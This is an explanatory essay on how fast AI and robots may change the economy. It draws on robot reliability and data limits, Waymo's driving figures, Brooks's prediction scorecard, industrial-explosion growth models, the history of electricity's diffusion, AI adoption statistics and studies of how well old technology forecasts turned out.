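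Forecasters can use Moravec's paradox to rank tasks by difficulty, but not to predict when machines will master them. The practical reasons for slow progress are more useful for that, and one is that physical tests take a long time. A software company can run thousands of copies of a coding test at once, while a robot folds one shirt at a time and someone has to unfold it before the next attempt. If a machine succeeds n times in a row, we can be 95% confident that it fails less than about 3/n of the time. Showing a failure rate below one in a thousand therefore takes about 3,000 successes in a row, or 100 hours for one robot at two minutes per attempt.

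Robots take longer to deploy where their failures can kill people. American roads see roughly one death per 80 million miles, so a driverless fleet would need to drive about 240 million miles without a death to show that it was at least as safe. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent, drove 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter of 2026. At that pace the test would take almost two years, and every major software update would make the earlier miles weaker evidence.

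Robots also wear out and need replacing, unlike copies of a program. The International Federation of Robotics reports in *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) that factories installed more than 600,000 robots in 2025, while the number in use rose 9% to 5 million. That is a net gain of about 410,000, so nearly 200,000 of the new robots replaced old ones.

Safety rules designed for older machines can make new ones more dangerous. Factory robots have a red stop button that cuts power to the motors. A two-legged robot stays upright only by constantly adjusting its balance, so cutting the power may make it fall on someone. Brooks (2026) explains in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that his former company, Rethink Robotics, had a similar problem with robot arms that could drop on a worker. The company solved it with a circuit that turned each unpowered motor into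 a brake, but nobody has yet invented an equivalent for a walking robot.

### How robots learn

Engineers used to program each movement of a robot. Many recent systems instead use one neural network, often called a vision-language-action model. It takes in camera images, a written instruction such as "put the cup in the sink" and the robot's current joint positions, and produces the next short movement. The robot makes the movement, takes new images and repeats the process many times a minute.

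Developers usually start with a model that has already learned from text and pictures on the web, so it can recognise a cup. They then add demonstrations in which a person steers the robot by remote control while the system records images and movements. Training adjusts the model until its movements match the person's as closely as possible. Developers can also train robots on videos of people at work or in simulation, where attempts cost little and crashes cause no damage. But simulators handle friction and soft materials poorly, and videos don't record how hard a hand is squeezing.

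A robot trained to copy people can fail in situations its demonstrations didn't cover. If it reaches slightly too far left, its camera shows a scene a little different from any in the training data, which makes its next movement less accurate too. The chance of a mistake also grows with the length of the job. A robot that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish a 50-step job without a mistake only about 60% of the time, and one that gets each step right 95% of the time will do so only about 8% of the time.

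A useful test report should include the number of attempts, whether the location was new to the robot, and how often a person stepped in. Company videos rarely include this information. According to Brooks's January scorecard, humanoid makers publish videos of robots handling objects on their own, but remote operators control the robots in every live demonstration of handling. He adds that the robots mostly pinch objects between two fingers, very slowly, and that their dances and somersaults are routines practised for one specific floor. He also says the homes in the videos are film sets with wide walkways and nobody else around.

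Brooks is a competitor with his own view of how to build robots, so his "all" may be too sweeping. If he is wrong, a company could easily show it by letting outsiders choose an unfamiliar home and publishing every attempt.

### The 100,000-year data gap

Language models improved quickly partly because people had already written an enormous amount of text. No comparable record exists of people's hand movements and the forces they apply. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, and at the company Ambi Robotics, tried to measure the difference in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"* (2025).

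According to his abstract for a talk at NYU, the estimate is the time a person would need to take in the words and images used to train a large model, around 100,000 years. Someone reading 250 words a minute without sleeping would get through about 13 trillion words in that time. Robots, by contrast, have very little good real-world data, especially on handling objects. Goldberg and Euchner (2026), in *Robotics, Art, and the 100,000-Year Data Gap*, point to friction and touch as particular difficulties in handling objects.

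The size of the data gap matters less than how quickly robots could fill it. Ten thousand robots running day and night would collect 100,000 years of data in ten years. The world's 5 million factory robots would collect as much in about a week, but the gap is in variety as much as in hours. Most factory robots repeat the same few movements, and a million recordings of one weld teach a robot almost nothing about doing laundry.

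Goldberg proposes to gather the data from robots doing paid work. A robot must be reliable enough to sell before it has that data, so he would begin with conventional engineering, such as hand-written programs and geometric models, and let learning take over gradually. Driverless taxis have followed a similar path, with each trip adding to the record of unusual situations. The supply of data then depends on the number of paying customers, which rises slowly at first.

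The Robot Report describes a heated dispute among roboticists over whether to collect more data or rely on conventional engineering. Elon Musk of Tesla and Jensen Huang of NVIDIA expect the methods behind chatbots to produce humanoids that can do surgery or serve as butlers within a few years. Goldberg's estimate is a good reason to doubt that schedule, but it can't show how long robots will take, because it assumes that they need about as much data as language models. They may need less, since people learn to drive in weeks and a robot that starts from a web-trained model doesn't have to learn from scratch what a cup is. If robots need a hundredth as much data, 10,000 varied robots could collect it in about five weeks.

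### What happened to self-driving cars

Companies have worked on driving longer than on any other physical skill, and forecasts about it are on record. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks begins the history of self-driving cars with a talk he attended in 1987 about a car driving itself on a motorway near Munich. Twenty years later, a race run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, convinced many people that such cars were practical. Brooks first rode in a predecessor of today's Waymo in 2012.

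By 2017 car and technology executives were promising driverless cars within a few years. Brooks collected 20 of their predictions and judges that none of the 18 due by the end of 2025 came true. In April 2019 Musk told investors that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. Tesla's service in Austin began in 2025 with 30 cars, each with an employee in the front passenger seat who could intervene.

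Brooks holds the executives to what he says they meant in 2017, a car that needs no human help at all. Passengers care more about whether a car arrives without a driver and takes them where they want to go, and by that standard the technology now works in several American cities. Waymo had an estimated 1,800 cars in five cities in August 2025, and by August 2026, according to Brooks, it had a licence for about 4,000 in San Francisco alone. In October, Waymo enlarged its service areas in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Nashville, Orlando and San Diego (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

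The best figures come from filings that California requires. In September 2026 Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides there, about 51,000 a day and 50% more than a year earlier. The table uses Hubbard's figures to compare the last two quarters. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the changes he reports.

| Waymo in California | April to June 2026 | July to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
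| Rides | about 4.2 million | 4.08 million |
| Miles driven | about 28 million | 33.3 million |
| Share of miles with no rider | 41.1% | 47.9% |
| Average ride | 3.93 miles | 4.25 miles |
| Stops for remote help per 1,000 miles | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Collisions of any kind per million miles | about 10 | 6.0 |

Waymo's growth has been uneven. It took its cars off freeways in May after several safety incidents and began bringing them back at the end of July. Summer ridership fell in the meantime. Almost half the miles its cars drive now bring in no revenue. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, or that cars were preparing new areas for service.

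Waymo still depends on people. Remote staff can tell a car to ignore a dead traffic light or to turn left instead of right, and gig workers earn around $20 for jobs like shutting a door that a passenger left open. Brooks wrote that cars were believed to need remote help every few miles. The California figures show one stop for help about every 200 miles, though they may not include help given to moving cars. At that rate, there were about 1,760 stops a day across some 44,000 rides. If each stop took five minutes to resolve, fewer than 20 people working eight-hour shifts could handle them all, so on an ordinary day remote help costs much less than drivers would.

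Self-driving cars find unusual conditions harder. On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but many stopped to ask a person to confirm that it was safe. The requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, and stationary cars blocked intersections until Waymo suspended the service. Human drivers mostly treated the dark lights as stop signs. The whole fleet faced the same unfamiliar situation at once, which is a risk of replacing many independent drivers with copies of one system.

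### Brooks's scorecard

On 1 January 2018, when these promises were at their height, Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robots and spaceflight, and said he would score them every January until 2050. In his eighth review, in January 2026, he concluded that they had "held up pretty well" and that he had been slightly too optimistic. That summer he scored seven more early, which left 19 open. The table lists the predictions most relevant to physical work.

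| Prediction made in 2018 | Brooks's date | Position in 2026, according to Brooks |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis that pick up and drop off anywhere in part of a major US city | not before 2032 | Waymo's service looks like this but has remote staff |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 largest US cities | not before 2028 | Waymo had five cities in 2025 and aimed for ten in 2026 |
| Laboratory robot that can get around almost any US home | not before 2026 | no demonstration |
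| Laboratory robot that carries a parcel from a van to inside the front door | not before 2025 | no plausible demonstration |
| Robot that helps elderly people with several physical tasks, such as washing | not before 2028 | no reliable demonstration of even one task |
| Dexterous robot hands generally available | 2030 to 2040 | very slow progress, except in suction grippers |

Brooks's record is good, partly because of how he worded his predictions. "Not before 2028" can only be wrong if the event happens earlier, so a forecaster who wrote "not before 2100" for every event would have a perfect record so far. His predictions with an end date are easier to get wrong. He expected the next big thing in AI to arrive between 2023 and 2027, and large language models did, though he admits he had no idea what it would be. He also expected private sub-orbital flights to run more than once a week by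 2026, but they don't.

Brooks's clearest miss was a forecast that was too pessimistic. By January 2025 Waymo had a driverless taxi service in San Francisco that, in his words, "looks and feels like" the one he had ruled out until 2032. He doesn't count it because people help the cars, but as a passenger would judge it, his forecast was about eight years too late. Executives' 2017 forecasts for driverless taxis were also wrong, by being years too early.

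He also did not foresee how fast one physical technology could scale. SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket had flown 46 times when he made his predictions and 582 times eight years later, a growth rate of 38% a year. About half the launches were for SpaceX itself, many to build its Starlink satellite network, so the company didn't have to wait for outside demand. A robot maker that used its own robots would have the same advantage.

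Brooks predicts that the dexterity of deployable robots will remain "pathetic compared to human hands" through 2036. He argues that companies are collecting the wrong data and teaching robots the wrong thing. Handling objects depends on controlling forces as they change, and he thinks current training tries to remove forces and inertia from the problem, which leaves something closer to a video-game character. A person can find a key at the bottom of a bag by touch, or shift several coins around in one hand, but no company has shown a robot doing anything similar. He also suggests, with less confidence, that learning may be the wrong approach altogether.

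He also thinks walking humanoids will stay too dangerous to work close to people, because the harm from a fall rises steeply with the robot's weight. Makers have responded with lighter robots, but these are too weak to lift an elderly person out of bed, one of the main jobs investors hope humanoids will do.

Brooks's argument about forces is persuasive for home care, but less so for the economy as a whole. Suction grippers have become much better than robot hands at picking items out of jumbled piles, and warehouses don't need robots to do it the way people do. Brooks expects machines sold as humanoids to end up with wheels, extra arms and simple grippers. If employers redesign jobs around such machines, robots could take over much physical work without matching the abilities of a human hand.

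### Counting robots

The International Federation of Robotics' (IFR) count of industrial robots is the best independent check on robot companies' claims. Factories installed 542,000 robots in 2024, more than twice as many as ten years earlier, according to IFR's *World Robotics 2025 report* (2025). IFR forecast 575,000 installations for 2025, but the total passed 600,000. It now expects 655,000 in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029, growth of about 7% a year after 2026.

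China installed 354,000 factory robots in 2025, 59% of the world total and a fifth more than in 2024. The rest of the world installed about 247,000, almost the same number as in 2024. American installations rose 12%, but Japan's fell 19% and Germany's fell 8%. Nearly all the growth in installations therefore came from China, which is hard to reconcile with a worldwide boom driven by better AI.

Ordinary robots could still spread much further in factories. IFR's *Press Releases* (2026) give a world average of 152 robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees, against 1,066 in South Korea. Matching the Korean level worldwide would take about seven times as many robots as now, or 35 million. At 9% growth a year, the world would reach that number in the late 2040s. Robots outside factories are spreading faster. Sales of professional service robots rose 24% in 2025 to almost 250,000, of which 117,000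 were for transport and logistics.

Under Wright's law, robot costs fall slowly if robot numbers grow slowly. The stock of factory robots has taken about seven years to double. If cumulative output doubles as slowly and each doubling cuts costs by 20%, robots get only about 3% cheaper a year. Humanoids start from a far smaller base, so their numbers can double faster and their prices could fall faster too.

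The federation's release on factory robots doesn't count humanoids separately, so the main source for humanoid sales is the companies that make them. One chief executive quoted by Brooks expects humanoids in 10% of American households by 2030. That would be about 13 million robots, more than twice the number now working in the world's factories. Others in the industry are more cautious. In December 2025 the chief technology officer of Agility Robotics told the Wall Street Journal that the company was still trying to work out how to make a humanoid that does useful work. Process Online's *IFR predicts the top five global robotics trends for 2026* likewise lists proving reliability and efficiency as the task for humanoids that year, and says car makers are leading the trials.

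Shipments alone would be a weak measure of progress, because a robot sold to a research laboratory counts the same as one that replaces a warehouse worker. Hours of paid work without a remote operator would be better. One modest benchmark is a Rethink robot, a fixed machine with a human-like upper body, which had worked 35,236 hours when an Oregon factory shut it down in late 2025.

### Robots that build robots

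Everything so far extends present trends, in which people build the robots. In *The industrial explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) ask what would happen if robots built robots. Tom Davidson, now at the research organisation Forethought, also wrote the earlier Open Philanthropy report on explosive growth. He and Hadshar assume that AI can already do all cognitive work, and they describe three stages of physical growth.

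At first AI directs human workers, for example through an earpiece. *The industrial explosion* estimates that this would double each worker's output, that better-run organisations would triple that, and that twice as many people would do manual work. Together these give a 12-fold increase in output, which the paper rounds to about 10. The total is sensitive to each guess, and would be only 3.4-fold if every factor were 1.5.

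In the second stage, robots and other machines replace the human workers, and factories build more factories. *The industrial explosion* argues that, with present-day physical technology, such a system could copy itself about once a year. The third stage relies on machines that assemble products atom by atom, and the amount of physical labour might then double in days.

The second stage rests on simple arithmetic. Suppose machines and buildings are worth three times what they produce in a year. If all their output went into making more of them, the stock would grow by a third each year and double in about 2.4 years. If robots let the same stock run day and night and produce twice as much, it would double in 1.4 years. If a tenth of the stock wore out and had to be replaced each year, the doubling time in the first case would rise from 2.4 years to 3.3.

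AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* makes the calculation in more detail, using US government input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other. It finds that if machines supplied cheap labour, physical output would double about once a year instead of once every few decades. Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth*, an interview about the same method, reports roughly annual doubling even with conservative assumptions and heavy regulation.

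Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, argue that self-improvement is more plausible in physical industry than in software. Growth models give this some support, because copying factories along with their robots raises output even without new ideas, while a software loop depends on them. But the argument holds only if machines can do every job in the production chain, including mining, repairs and construction. Today's 5 million industrial robots can't do most of those jobs, so their number is a poor guide to where the doubling would start.

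Annual doubling would turn 5 million robots into 5 billion in ten years. Davidson and MacAskill also discuss weekly doubling, which could last only briefly. If 5 million robots weighing 100 kilograms each doubled in number every week, after a year they would weigh more than a third as much as the Earth.

Materials are a problem well before that point, because mines and power stations take time to open. If output doubles every year and a mine takes five years to plan and build, its owners must plan for 32 times the demand they see when they start. The Forethought interview argues that scarcity of raw materials isn't a hard barrier, and the Earth's crust does hold enormous quantities of iron and aluminium.

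The effect of such delays is easy to estimate. Suppose that the economy would double in a year if new equipment started work the moment someone paid for it, and that it actually starts L years later. The equipment that arrives today was paid for by a smaller economy, so the growth rate g solves

g = 0.69 · e^(−gL)

where 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, is the continuous growth rate that doubles something in one year.

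| Delay before new equipment works | Doubling time | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 year | 100% |
| 2 years | 2 years | 41% |
| 5 years | 3.1 years | 25% |
| 10 years | 4.6 years | 16% |

With a two-year delay, growth still passes the 30% threshold for explosive growth, but with a five-year delay it does not. The formula treats all equipment alike, though a robot might take weeks to make and a dam a decade. AI planners might also build faster than people. Still, the interview's claim about heavy regulation is more plausible for rules that add cost than for permits that add years.

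Countries could choose to shorten those delays. According to the interview, competition would make restraint hard to sustain, since a country that held back would soon fall far behind in industrial and military strength. Davidson and MacAskill think authoritarian governments might have a structural advantage here, and that such a government could lose the race to AGI and still win the industrial race. China already installs more factory robots each year than the rest of the world combined.

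## The delay between an invention and its widespread use

Most technologies took far longer to spread than to build. Diffusion is the spread of a technology from its first working version to general use, and a breakthrough can come decades before it changes the economy. AI might seem free of such delays because new software can reach a phone in seconds, while mines and power stations take years to build.

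The delay matters as much for growth as the size of the productivity gain. Suppose a technology doubles the output of every worker who uses it. If it takes 40 years to reach everyone, it adds about 1.7% a year to output per worker. If it takes ten years, it adds about 7% a year, and if it takes five, about 15%. Fitting a century of economic change into a decade therefore requires technologies to spread quickly as well as be invented quickly.

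### Electric motors in steam-age factories

In the 1980s, economists were puzzled that productivity grew slowly while microelectronics, lasers and biotechnology advanced quickly. David (1990), in *The Dynamo and the Computer*, looked for an answer in the history of the dynamo, or electric generator. According to History News Network's *It took decades for the economic impact of electricity to become clear*, light bulbs were available by 1879 and New York and London had generating stations by 1881, yet in 1900 there was little sign that electricity was making business more efficient.

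A steam-powered factory had one engine, which turned a long shaft, and belts carried power from the shaft to each machine. *Historical perspective on the value of electricity in American manufacturing* describes how owners replaced this system in three stages between 1880 and 1930. They first replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shaft. Later they gave each group of machines its own motor and a shorter shaft, and eventually they gave every machine its own motor and removed the shafts. Electricity saved only a little energy, and most of the gain came from the new ways of organising a factory that it made possible.

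David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, explain that once the shafts were gone, walls no longer had to support heavy overhead machinery, so owners could build light, single-storey factories and arrange machines in the order of the work. They could also rearrange one department without stopping the others. But few owners would scrap a working steam-age factory to get these benefits. Many waited until the investment boom of the 1920s, when they were building new plants.

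Electricity supplied just over half of the power used in American factories in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929. Manufacturing productivity, measured as output for a given amount of labour and capital, grew by more than 5% a year in the 1920s, after growing by less than 1% a year for about three decades. Over the decade, productivity rose 76% in manufacturing but only 22% in the private economy as a whole, and American income per person stayed close to its 2% trend.

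Slow reorganisation explains only part of the forty-year delay. Electricity from utilities became much cheaper only after about 1914, as large power stations replaced factories' own generators. Mass immigration from Europe also ended, and by the early 1920s industrial wages were 50% to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade before. David and Wright attribute the productivity surge to electricity and the new labour market together. Their account is good evidence that a technology needs other changes around it, but those changes needn't always take forty years.

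Steam power was slow to raise productivity. The IMF cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that its gains came only after 1830, because the industries that used it were at first a small part of the economy.

### How long technologies took to reach each country

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimates how long after their invention 15 technologies were adopted in 166 countries over two centuries. The average delay was 45 years, and countries adopted newer technologies faster than older ones. *How do new technologies diffuse*, a working paper from the World Intellectual Property Organization, extends the method to 31 technologies in 139 countries, including recent digital and clean-energy technologies. It finds an average delay of 41 years and also finds that delays have shortened.

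The trend towards shorter delays looks real. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that lagging countries caught up three times as fast on technologies developed since 1925 as on earlier ones. Some of the shortening may reflect incomplete data, though, because a country that will adopt a recent invention twenty years from now isn't yet counted as a late adopter.

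The 45-year average is too long for forecasting growth in the richest countries because it includes many countries much poorer than those where the inventions began. It also measures when a technology arrives, which can be long before people use it heavily. Comin and Mestieri (2013), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?*, found that poor countries have been catching up with rich ones in how soon they get new technologies but falling behind in how much they use them. In the World Intellectual Property Organization's data, developing economies use a technology about half as intensively as advanced ones. A chatbot can arrive in most countries on the day of its release, but that is little evidence of how soon people there will use it heavily.

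### Narayanan and Kapoor's case for decades

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, applies this history to AI. The Knight First Amendment Institute published it. By "normal" they mean that AI resembles electricity or the internet, whose effects were enormous but took decades. They start from the premise that AI changes the economy when people use it, and that several stages separate a better model from that use. The table adapts slides that Narayanan prepared for a World Bank conference.

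| Stage | Example | What slows it | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventing methods | Large language models | Researchers crowd into the same ideas | Benchmarks |
| Building products | AI code editors | AI that can do a task but not reliably | Trials with professionals |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps | Learning curves, safety | Surveys |
| Adaptation | Firms and institutions reorganising | Old structures, laws and norms | Economic statistics |

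Safety concerns limit how quickly AI spreads in uses where mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor compiled about 50 uses of software that predicts what will happen to individuals, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most still rely on simple statistical formulas that are decades old. More complex systems can fail in ways that tests don't reveal. Epic's tool for warning hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it partly relied on the doctor's diagnosis.

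This evidence is weaker if newer methods would predict little better than the old formulas, because hospitals and courts would then lose little by waiting. But the sepsis tool shows why a cautious hospital would want trials in its own wards, and those take time however good the model is.

Habits and organisations slow the adoption of AI even where errors do little harm. By August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an estimate that this raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that an hour with AI produced about a quarter more than an hour without it. Workers have to change their routines before they gain more, and firms may have to change their hiring, training and management, as factory owners did when they adopted electric power.

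Narayanan and Kapoor's other main premise is that AI learns more slowly when it has to learn from real-world experience. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, mastered chess in hours by playing against itself, while driverless cars took more than two decades because developers couldn't safely let them practise on public roads at anything like that rate. Much of the knowledge within a company is also unwritten, so AI may have to learn it on the job, one company at a time. Better products then depend on wider use, and vice versa, which slows both.

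Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the economic effects will take decades even if AI methods improve arbitrarily fast. This is their boldest claim, because the evidence on habits and hospitals comes from AI that people had to manage closely, and more capable systems might remove some of the obstacles themselves.

In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor defended the argument in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology. They separated deployment, which makes a feature available, from diffusion, which requires people to use it. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users chose them on any given day. Use of these models rose sharply after GPT-5 included an automatic switch that chose the model for the user, which shows how quickly a barrier to diffusion can fall.

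Narayanan and Kapoor concede that instant deployment has probably made diffusion slightly faster, and that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. They don't describe what the world will look like in 2035 or 2045, which makes their view harder to score than a dated forecast.

*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, restates the argument about jobs but adds that the argument doesn't cover misuse. A criminal with a capable AI system doesn't have to reorganise a company before doing harm.

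### Ways around the delay

A research laboratory can use AI in its own work before the rest of the economy adopts it. By its own ratings, Anthropic was already letting Claude lead about a quarter of its research while most firms were still deciding how to use chatbots. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* examines the assumptions behind slow timelines and considers whether developers could build AGI entirely inside a laboratory. If they could, AI's capabilities might advance much faster than its use, but if AI has to learn from ordinary workplaces, slow adoption would slow capability too.

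AI also needs less new equipment than electricity did. Households in the 1990s had to buy a computer and pay for a slow telephone connection to get online, whereas new AI features appear on devices people already own. And AI can help install itself, for example by writing the software that connects it to a company's records.

Programmers offer the best evidence that AI can come into wide use quickly. Coding agents, which write and change software with little supervision, became a distinct kind of product in the first half of 2025. *Agentic Much?* (2026) estimates that by 21 February 2026, developers were using them in 22% to 29% of 128,018 projects on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. But programmers can adopt AI unusually easily because their work is already digital and they can set up the tools themselves. OpenAI sends engineers to help customers such as the tractor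 maker John Deere, which suggests that installing AI elsewhere still takes a lot of human work.

New firms might bypass slow organisations. Offsetting Behaviour's *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026) quotes a warning from the trading firm Citadel Securities that people are confusing AI's ability to improve itself with the speed of its adoption. "Schumpeterian displacement" refers to the economist Joseph Schumpeter's description of how new firms drive out old ones. A company founded around AI has no old procedures to replace, much like a factory built in the 1920s with a motor on every machine. It still has to raise money, obtain licences and win customers, so this route should be faster in software than in medicine.

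oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, objects that gradual effects at first don't show that AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies. This is a fair criticism of any argument that relies only on early adoption figures. Narayanan and Kapoor's other premises, about safety and unwritten knowledge, would still apply to a much more capable system, though perhaps with less force.

### Adoption by 2026

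Headline figures for AI adoption measure very different things. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, and Narayanan and Kapoor point out that it had apparently only doubled that number a year later. Growth then picked up, and in October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said more than 800 million people were using it every week. In that figure, someone who asks one question a week counts the same as someone who works with it all day.

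The share of American firms using AI rose from about 18% to 22% in eight months, according to Census Bureau figures cited by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis (2026) in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*. If the share keeps rising by half a percentage point a month, it will reach 80% in just under ten years. If it follows the S-shaped curve often used to model adoption, it will take about seven. Neither projection measures how much work firms do with AI.

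Companies' use of AI is also growing faster than its effect on their profits. *The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, 2026) found that more large companies were expanding their use of AI agents than a year earlier, but the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit hardly changed and remained well under half.

The next table compares AI with earlier technologies. The figure for homes with electric light comes from Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, and the internet figure comes from the Census Bureau.

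| Technology | Time since the starting point | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Electric light | About 20 years after the light bulb | 3% of homes |
| Electric power in factories | 38 years after the first power stations | Just over half of factory power |
| Personal computer | 3 years after the first mass-market product | 20% of American adults |
| Internet | 4 years after the first popular web browser | 18% of American households |
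| Generative AI | 2 years after the first mass-market product | 40% of American adults |
| AI in business | Almost 4 years after ChatGPT | 22% of American firms |

Generative AI has reached people faster than any other technology in the table, but much of its lead comes from being cheap and easy to try. The comparison also depends on the start date. Counted from AlexNet in 2012, AI is 14 years old, and its spread still looks fast compared with electricity's but much less so compared with the internet's. Only the factory power row measures depth of use, and there the large productivity gains came only after electricity supplied more than half of that power.

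### More code, few more releases

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) traced the effects of AI from writing code to the finished product. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and matched each one who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier. Comparing adopters with current non-adopters would have been misleading, because many non-adopters may use AI privately. The table shows activity after developers had adopted all three generations of tools, from programs that complete a line of code to agents that work alone.

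| What the study counted | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (finished versions for users) | 1.3 times |

The gain shrinks at almost every step because people still have to review code, combine it and decide what to publish. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human work that follows. That is close to the 0.3 Jones and Tonetti assume for the whole economy, which gives their low figure some support, though only from one industry.

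Users gained even less. The number of new apps rose in most of the four marketplaces the study examined, including Apple's and Google's, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of them. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the extra apps are poor or people need longer to find them. The study also couldn't cover software that companies build for their own use, which may account for much of the benefit.

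The size of the increase in coding is also uncertain. Developers chose when to adopt the tools, and people may do so just as they begin a busy project, although the matching should remove some of this effect. In a randomised trial that Demirer and colleagues cite, AI agents made experienced developers 19% slower. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026) estimates that AI writes 29% of new American functions in the programming language Python, but that this raised online code contributions by only 3.6%. That average includes developers who barely use AI, so it doesn't contradict the larger gains among heavy users.

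### Output and jobs

National statistics don't yet show a break from past trends. The journalist Derek Thompson, whose essay Narayanan and Kapoor discuss in their May 2026 piece, observed that American GDP growth had been average and unemployment was below 5%. Employment and wages were rising even in some jobs that had seemed vulnerable to automation. If the estimate for August 2024 was right, AI had by then added at most about half a percentage point a year to productivity growth since ChatGPT's release, which is too little to stand out from ordinary variation.

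Young workers may be an exception. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen (2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen well behind that of their peers. They found no widespread displacement, and other changes in those industries could explain part of the gap.

The productivity surge of the 1920s was much broader than anything AI has produced so far. Productivity growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main American manufacturing groups, while Syverson's industry figures for AI were mixed.

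## How past long-range technology forecasts turned out

People who predict that AI will transform the economy within a decade, or that it will take several, are forecasting ten or more years ahead. People have made long-range technology forecasts for generations, and enough of the dates have passed to check them. In 2019 Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, studied old forecasts to find out how far to trust new ones. He concluded that we can learn very little from them, mostly because of how people wrote them.

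### What makes a forecast scorable

A forecast can be scored if it states something that will clearly have happened or not by a known date. In 1980 forecasters expected world population to grow from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000. The actual figure was about 6.1 billion, so the forecast was slightly too high. A 1964 forecast that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988 cannot be scored without knowing how accurate a reliable forecast has to be. Forecasters that year also predicted a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991, but whether they were right depends on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of people.

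Even a precise forecast is hard to check without good records. A 1967 forecast put the number of Americans aged 14 and over at 232 million in 2000. Researchers trying to score it found two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which counted people from age 15 instead of 14.

Missing probabilities do more damage, because a hit rate means little without them. Suppose two people each make ten forecasts and five come true. One gave every forecast a 50% chance and the other gave every forecast 90%. The first has perfect calibration, which is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. A common measure of accuracy, the Brier score, is the average of

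(p − o)²

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. The cautious forecaster scores 0.25. The confident one scores 0.01 on each hit and 0.81 on each miss, an average of 0.41. Most long-range forecasters of the past gave no probabilities, or used words like "possibly", which people understand in very different ways.

Hit rates also depend on how hard the forecasts were. A forecaster can build a good record with easy predictions, such as that the world will have more than 5 billion people in ten years. Comparing forecasts with a poll from the time, or with a simple extension of past trends, would show whether the forecaster did better than common sense, but Muehlhauser found that such comparisons were usually missing. He also found that the people who ran or funded even the most prominent long-range studies had apparently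 never checked the forecasts, so the forecasters had little reason to be careful.

Writers who believe in long-range forecasting quote a few old predictions that look prescient, and sceptics quote a few that look absurd. Because these examples are selected, they don't show how often forecasts were right. A futurist who makes 500 predictions and gets 4% of them right can still cite 20 correct ones.

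### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

In 1967 Herman Kahn, the leading futurist of his day, and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which lists 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts from industry and universities score all 100.

Each expert rated each forecast from 1, for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, for one that made the expert wonder what the forecasters had been thinking. A 3 meant "not yet". About 45% of the forecasts counted as accurate, meaning their average rating was 2 or lower. The best included cheap worldwide communication, widespread use of computers in business, and satellite broadcasts direct to homes. The worst included human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

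About 80% of the forecasts in computing and communication were correct, compared with fewer than half in every other field. Albright's explanation is that these technologies had already been getting better and cheaper for some time by 1967, and continued to do so. Each fall in cost allowed more people to use them and work on improving them. Forecasters could therefore be right by expecting an existing trend to continue, without having to foresee a breakthrough.

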